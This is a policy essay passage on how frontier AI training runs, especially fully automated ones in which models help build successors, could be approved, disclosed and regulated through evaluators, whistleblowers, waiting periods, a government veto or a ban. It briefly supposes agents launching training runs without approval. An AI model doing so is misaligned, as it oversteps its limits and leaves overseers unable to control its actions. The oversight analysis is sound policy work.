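Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected to the comparison. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), which cites a CNBC report, she pointed out that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it. The proposed evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thought that if the company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions,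 they would look much like an internal compliance department.

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they can force a company to make an informed decision. This helps because an executive who approves a run after an evaluator has described its main danger can't claim ignorance later. But it works only if the evaluator can publish the warning, or at least deliver it to directors who don't depend on that executive.

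Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it must also describe its material risks to investors in regular filings, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. It probably words these filings more carefully than a blog post. But securities law protects people who might lose money on the shares. If a training run endangered the public but promised large profits, a sentence or two about general risks might satisfy investors. A private company doesn't have to publish regular filings.

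### What redaction hides

Anthropic may redact a public Risk Report for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It discloses where each redaction is and aims to give a brief reason. Readers still can't tell whether a redaction hides a training method that a rival would like to copy or a test result that would change their minds.

Outsiders had this problem in the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold. Anthropic's rules for reviewers would help a little, because a reviewer has to say whether any redaction is material to a disagreement with the company. The public would then know that the experts disagreed and that the reason was in the redacted text, but it still couldn't judge who was right.

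Omission is harder to detect than redaction because it leaves no mark on the page. If the head of research ran five tests of a model and reported four, the report wouldn't show that one was missing. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission in his September essay that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

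The record of an approval needs much less secrecy than the evidence behind it. A company could publish who approved a run, on what date, whether anyone qualified objected, how many times the run halted and who allowed it to restart. None of this would help a competitor train a better model. The computing budget and the test results might, so the company could show those to a reviewer in private. Outsiders could then see whether the company had followed its rule and whom to question if it hadn't, though they still couldn't judge whether the approval was wise.

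### Employees as a source

Employees can notice what a company has left out of its public reports. Anthropic's staff with regular clearance see lightly redacted Risk Reports, and some see unredacted ones. Any of them could recognise if the public version gave a false impression.

Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on staff reports of possible policy breaches, including anonymous and unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so an engineer who thinks the RSO improperly approved an automated run can reach the board without going through the RSO. The policy should give the same guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, but it does not.

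Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such an agreement. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

The law gives some employees more protection than a company's promise. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against staff who warn California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger from catastrophic risk. The company must run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the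 pretraining team who notices that agents are launching training runs on their own might not qualify.

That engineer could fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, so if a company's framework says that no fully automated run may start without approval, an unapproved run may be illegal, and an engineer who reports it has much better protection. If the approval rule exists only in an internal memo, the engineer may have nothing illegal to report. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. That protection could apply if the company had told investors that people approve every large run.

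Legal protection is weaker than it sounds, because it mostly lets employees sue after they lose their jobs. Someone who has valuable shares and close colleagues and works in a small field may still keep quiet. A company that wants early warnings should thank employees for raising concerns even when they turn out to be wrong, just as it should when they stop training unnecessarily.

### The case for giving government a veto

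Giving outsiders more information may not be enough. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures, which Anthropic had long supported, did not go far enough. On November 30, he proposed a federal law that would let the government block frontier training runs. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

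Amodei would build the law on five principles, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports this too.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
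- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
- The government would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

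This would be a limited form of outside permission. A company could start a run unless the government objected, so the government would need to hear about it in time to object. The outline requires the risk assessment when training begins, which helps, but for a fully automated run it should come earlier.

The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on judging whether humans understand the process, because an inspector can check whether a model did any research before a certain date.

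Suppose each generation takes 60 days to train and the newest model always does the research. A company could finish about six generations a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait per generation would reduce that to about five, a 60-day wait to about three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 to the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

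These figures exaggerate the slowdown, because the older model can keep working while the new one waits. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14 days would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept them up throughout, and its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay it by only two or three days. These estimates are all medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a wait is useful mainly for what people do during it.

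The 60-day waiting period also ends whether or not anyone is satisfied. On day 61 the company could let the new model run training unattended without asking anyone outside, unless another part of the law prevented it. The company would still need its own approver, who could use the 60 days to have people test the model.

Lifland's more fundamental criticism concerns the power to block. Amodei wants a clear administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that nobody can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is this weak, and would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than risk. But Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block, because a company can't be trusted to weigh the risks of its own work against the public's interest. This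 is the strongest argument for outside permission, because even if the directors, the safety team and the trustees are all conscientious, the people who would suffer from a disaster did not choose them.

AI companies could instead agree on limits among themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds warmly to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would promise not to train past a common limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies could start without waiting for Congress. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later in reinforcement learning. The companies would also be free to drop the limits,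 just as they can amend their frameworks.

### The case for a ban

Others think no company should be able to approve such a run, even with a licence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

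Campaigners have made similar demands. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a newer movement, Team Human, which wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

If the case for a ban is right, whoever inside a company has the authority to approve a run should refuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to know how to carry out the last stage of automation safely, which gives the case some force, because it would be strange to give someone the authority to approve an activity that nobody knows how to do safely.

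One reply is that a ban has the same problem with definitions as an approval rule. Reason argues that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise today's AI. A ban limited to fully automated training would avoid that, but the law would still have to define what counts as a real human decision, and inspectors would need records showing who made each decision. An internal approval rule would produce those records anyway.

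Another reply is that a ban in one country would let another take the lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal their designs. This is plausible for a modest delay but less convincing for a permanent ban, since a determined country could eventually do the research itself. Most supporters of a ban therefore also want an international agreement.

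A ban that ends when scientists agree that the work is safe resembles a licence with a very demanding standard. The main difference is who can allow the work. An agency could grant a licence in weeks, but Congress would have to change a ban.

### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Established companies can afford auditors, evaluators and lawyers more easily than start-ups. Hill noted that constant supervision of banks is expensive and can strengthen the large ones, and that people often accuse supervisors of getting too close to the banks.

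People who favour regulation share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The details of Amodei's plan answer some of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that it covers only companies at or near the frontier. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A permission rule for fully automated frontier runs would also fall mainly on the established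 companies, the few that can afford the chips for such a run.

Capture remains a danger in the day-to-day operation of the rules. An agency might hire its experts from the AI companies, accept their tests as the standard and lose staff to them for higher salaries. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to keep companies from choosing their own evaluators or drafting the thresholds alone. But it is a weak argument for leaving the decision entirely to the companies, because they would then already have the control that capture could give them.

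### Whether the government can be trusted with a veto

The federal government already reviews some advanced models, but outsiders know little about how. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and could not establish which models it covered or who had access to the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

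Some secrecy about the evidence in a particular case is justified, because a published list of what a model can do in cyberattacks would help attackers. But if the criteria for the decision are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the government refused a training run because it was dangerous or because officials disliked the company.

A government that could block training runs could refuse a safe one to punish a company, or approve a reckless one in return for a favour. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic when it declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products, as Techdirt reports. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law, so judges disagree about how far such powers go. The power to block training runs would give a government more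 leverage in a dispute like this one.

The government's competence to decide is a separate problem. In June the US government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that Washington had no settled procedure. In September, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) raised doubts about whether the federal government was willing or able to act at all. An agency would also have to compete for specialists with companies that pay far more.

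The best reply is that these problems come mostly from the lack of a proper law. Congress could list the permitted reasons for blocking a run, require written decisions and let companies appeal to a court. American merger law is a possible model. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they must persuade a court to stop the merger. A similar rule for fully automated training would give the government notice and time to object, without letting an official block a run simply by not responding.

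Merger law puts the burden of proof on the government, though, and that would be a mistake here. Officials examining a merger can study prices, customers and rival firms, while almost everything anyone knows about a training run comes from the company and its models. If the evidence doesn't show that an unattended run is safe, a court should uphold the refusal.
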